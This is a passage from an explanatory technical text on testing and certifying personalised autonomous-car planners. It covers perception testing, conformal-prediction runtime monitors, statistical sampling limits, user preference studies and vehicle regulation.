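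False detections don't break any safety rule, but they make the car brake unnecessarily. They can also corrupt the preference data, because a user who rejects such a drive may appear to dislike caution.

Testing perception requires a separate record of where people really were, for example from position trackers worn by volunteers on a test track. Testers should count encounters with people as well as video frames, because a system that misses 1 per cent of frames at random will usually detect the person in the next frame, but if it misses 1 per cent of people in every frame, the car could hit them. A detection should count only if it comes early enough for the car to stop. Testers should also report separate figures for darkness, rain, children and partly hidden people, because a good overall rate can hide a poor one in any of these groups.

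*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses measured perception errors to verify the safety of a whole system. The method treats each perceived value as the true value plus an error, and uses recorded runs to estimate limits that the error should stay within throughout at least 95 per cent of runs. Reachability analysis then computes a set containing every state the system could reach if the errors stay within those limits. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe with at least 95 per cent probability, assuming the system model is correct and future runs resemble the recorded ones.

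A single worst-case limit would make this set very large, so the researchers divide the possible states into regions and give each its own limit. They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser measurements to steer round a corner. With their best settings, they showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. An earlier method, whose limits vary with time instead of position, gave 20 centimetres. In further test runs, the errors stayed within the new method's limits in 96.6 to 97.7 per cent of cases.

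In another test, a neural network located a small car in images that the researchers had blurred to imitate bad conditions. The researchers set the limits using runs with the same kind of blur as the test runs, so the results don't show that the limits would hold in conditions missing from the recordings. Treating perception as "true value plus error" also works better for the distance to a wall than for an undetected pedestrian, who has no measured value.

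### Monitoring and conformal prediction

A runtime monitor evaluates the formula while the car drives. If the margin becomes too small, the monitor can alert the driver or trigger a fallback, such as a controlled stop. Because the future is unknown, many monitors check statements about the past, such as "the car has kept its distance for the last four steps".

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that estimate robustness from images. Each monitor subtracts an allowance for error from its estimate. If the result is above zero, the monitor certifies that the rule has been kept. Otherwise, it reports that the outcome is uncertain.

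The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a probability bound. Suppose engineers have 19 recorded drives for which they know the true distances. At one random moment in each drive, they calculate by how many metres the monitor overestimated the robustness, counting underestimates as zero. In order, the errors are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.5.

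When the errors from n drives are sorted from smallest to largest, the allowance for a permitted failure rate α is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 19 drives and α = 10 per cent, this is position 18, where the error is 0.8 metres. If the monitor estimates a robustness of 1.1 on a new drive, it subtracts the allowance and certifies a robustness of at least 0.3. If it estimates 0.5, the same subtraction gives −0.3, and the monitor reports the outcome as uncertain.

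The method assumes that the 19 old drives and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error is at least 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. This argument needs no assumption about how the monitor works or how its errors are distributed.

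A 99 per cent bound needs at least 99 calibration drives. With 19, the formula gives position 20 in a list of 19 errors. The rule printed by Hoxha and colleagues would then return the largest error, 1.5, which guarantees only 95 per cent. Their own experiments used at least 1,000 calibration drives, so this problem did not arise there.

Exchangeability fails if the new drive comes from a different mix of situations, for example after a move to another city or a change of camera. Personalisation can also break it. If the calibration drives come from cautious users, the allowance may be too small for a user whose car approaches crossings faster and sees pedestrians from different positions.

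Even when the assumption holds, the bound is guaranteed only on average over all drives. If nine drives in ten involve no pedestrian, and the bound holds on 95 per cent of those but only 45 per cent of the others, the overall rate is still 90 per cent. A camera that misses a pedestrian on one drive in a hundred may not change the allowance, because the calculation ignores the largest tenth of the errors.

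Hoxha and colleagues tested their monitors on 567 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For every rule, the bounds held at least 90 per cent of the time, which was the target. However, for one rule that they class as safety-critical, their main monitor wrongly certified 31.9 per cent of the moments when the rule was broken. The rule was broken only about 4 per cent of the time, so these errors barely changed the overall rate.

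A stricter version of the guarantee covers every moment of a drive at once. It produced no false certificates in the tests, but it certified this rule at only 52 per cent of moments, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary version. When the researchers joined three safety-critical rules with "and", the combined rule held at 34 per cent of moments but the stricter version certified none of them, so a car that stopped whenever its monitor was uncertain would spend most of its time stopped.

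The Waymo images were also simpler than camera images. The researchers drew small overhead views from the recorded scenes, so the test did not cover cases where a camera fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

With this method, a single calibration can cover many formulas. If each part of a formula has a valid lower bound, taking the minimum or maximum of those bounds gives a valid lower bound for the whole. Hoxha and colleagues don't consider weights, but the same reasoning extends to them if the calibration gives a lower bound for every predicate at every step. This is because multiplying by a positive weight keeps a lower bound valid. To check whether a drive is lawful, though, a monitor needs only the unweighted formula, which is the same for every user.

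Conformal methods can also help translate plain language into temporal logic, as in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which combines them with semantic verification. Any such calibration applies only to instructions similar to those in the calibration data, and an average success rate does not show that a particular safety rule was translated correctly.

### Proof and sampling

In the 2024 safety test by Karagulle and colleagues, a support vector machine trained with unlawful examples chose the lawful drive in all fifty test pairs. A classifier with a true error rate of 5.8 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only error rates above about 5.8 per cent, or 7.1 per cent with a two-sided interval. Both limits hold only if the fifty pairs are a random sample of those the car will meet, but the unlawful drives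 came from a simulator, and the researchers warn that they may not be realistic.

If a large number of trials produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 47,000 if they recorded one miss. They would have to start again after any software change that could affect detection.

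The soundness of WSTL is proved, so it requires no trials and covers every pair of drives, but only relative to the formula. The published stop-sign rule has its inequality reversed. The proof would still hold for that rule, but the score would rank every car that stops past the sign above every car that stops short of it.

Falsification can find failures that random tests would probably miss. The software searches for conditions that make the system break the specification, for example by repeatedly changing a pedestrian's path to reduce the robustness. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification, because an unsuccessful search does not prove that no failure exists. Its results also do not show how often failures occur, since the software deliberately chooses difficult cases, so a designer also needs random sampling to estimate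 how common the remaining faults are.

### Measuring whether the car suits its user

A model can predict a user's answers well without producing drives that the user likes. The direct test is to let people compare finished drives without knowing which settings produced them. Three comparisons are especially informative:

- **A default.** If users don't prefer their own settings to a good standard style, the questions have wasted their time. The default should be a style that people generally like, because beating a bad one proves little.
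- **Another user's settings.** Two participants can each try both sets of weights. If each prefers their own, the weights probably capture personal taste. If both prefer the same set, it may simply be a better way to drive.
- **The user's own demonstration.** This shows whether the software has lost something the user values, such as smoothness. The same low-level controller should replay both drives, or participants may be judging the controller. Since people often want a calmer style than their own, a demonstration is not necessarily the ideal.

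The order of the drives can influence the answers, so it should vary between participants. In the driving-simulator study in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), each of 21 participants took four routes. For each of two tasks, one route came from a planner that accounted for the driver's trust and the other from a planner that did not. The researchers randomised the order and balanced it across participants. The same design would suit a test of personalised weights, which the study did not include.

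The studies of weighted formulas are too small to establish how well personalisation works. In the 4C pilot by Karagulle and colleagues, three of four participants preferred the blended drive to the alternative. The 95 per cent interval for the share of people who prefer the blended drive runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, so the pilot doesn't show which drive most people prefer. If 30 of 40 participants had preferred it, the interval would have been about 59 to 87 per cent.

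Asking four people twenty questions each would not solve the problem, because one person's answers tend to agree with each other. It would show more precisely what those four people like, but little about what anyone else likes. The range of participants also matters. In the 2024 study with fifty comparisons, all the participants were between 25 and 35 and three quarters were men, so the results may not apply to older passengers.

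Researchers should also report the clearance and speed of the drives people choose. Otherwise a system could appear better at personalisation only because it leaves smaller safety margins. A trial over several weeks could measure how often users override the car or switch it off.

### Certifying many personalised controllers

Testing every user's controller from scratch is impractical. Geng and colleagues report verification times of about 150 to 230 hours for the versions of their method they tried on the racing car. At 200 hours each, verifying controllers for 10,000 users would take two million hours. Each controller would also need to be verified again whenever its user's weights changed.

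Bajcsy and Fisac suggest treating people's critical needs as constraints that must always hold and their values as an objective to optimise. They also argue that safety should hold for any conceivable human behaviour. In a personalised car, that includes any feedback a user might give, even if it is careless or malicious.

Positive weights meet this requirement for the formula itself because they never change which trajectories satisfy it. Every user's planner therefore has the same set of lawful plans from the same starting point. A minimum margin on the unweighted robustness is also the same for everyone.

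The weights affect which lawful plan the car chooses, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. One user's car may reach a crossing slowly and another's at the speed limit. A proof that the car always has a lawful way to continue must cover both cases, and so must the tests of perception, braking and solving time.

| Property | How to establish it | When to repeat the work |
|---|---|---|
| No weights rank an unlawful drive above a lawful one | One proof for all positive weights | The scoring method changes |
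| The formula matches the rule | Labelled test drives | The rule or formula changes |
| Perception errors stay within the margin | Tests over all permitted speeds and positions | The sensors or software change, or new weights lead to untested conditions |
| The solver meets its deadline | Timed tests over the permitted range of weights | The solver, computer or range changes |
| The car follows its plans | Track tests over all permitted manoeuvres | The vehicle changes, or new weights lead to untested manoeuvres |
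| The drive suits the user | Blinded comparisons | The user's weights change noticeably |

A manufacturer could approve a range of weights in advance, but it would have to test many combinations within that range, not only the extremes, because a small change in the weights can switch the planner from waiting for a pedestrian to passing in front of her. In the 2025 robot experiment by Karagulle and colleagues, reversing one of five answers visibly changed the planned path. Before using newly learned weights, the car could test them on a fixed library of simulated scenes, check the unweighted robustness and solving time, and keep the old weights if any scene failed.

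The law does not generally require a proof in temporal logic. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines checks of the manufacturer's safety processes with vehicle tests and reporting on vehicles in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did with Tesla's rolling stop. A proof can support a safety case under any of these systems, but it does not replace evidence about the actual vehicle.

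United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the European Union applies, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system, and it counts changes to configuration parameters as updates. New weights sent to a car could therefore count as an update, but it is less clear whether weights the car learns by itself would. A manufacturer could reduce this uncertainty by seeking approval for the whole range of weights and for the software that checks each new set.
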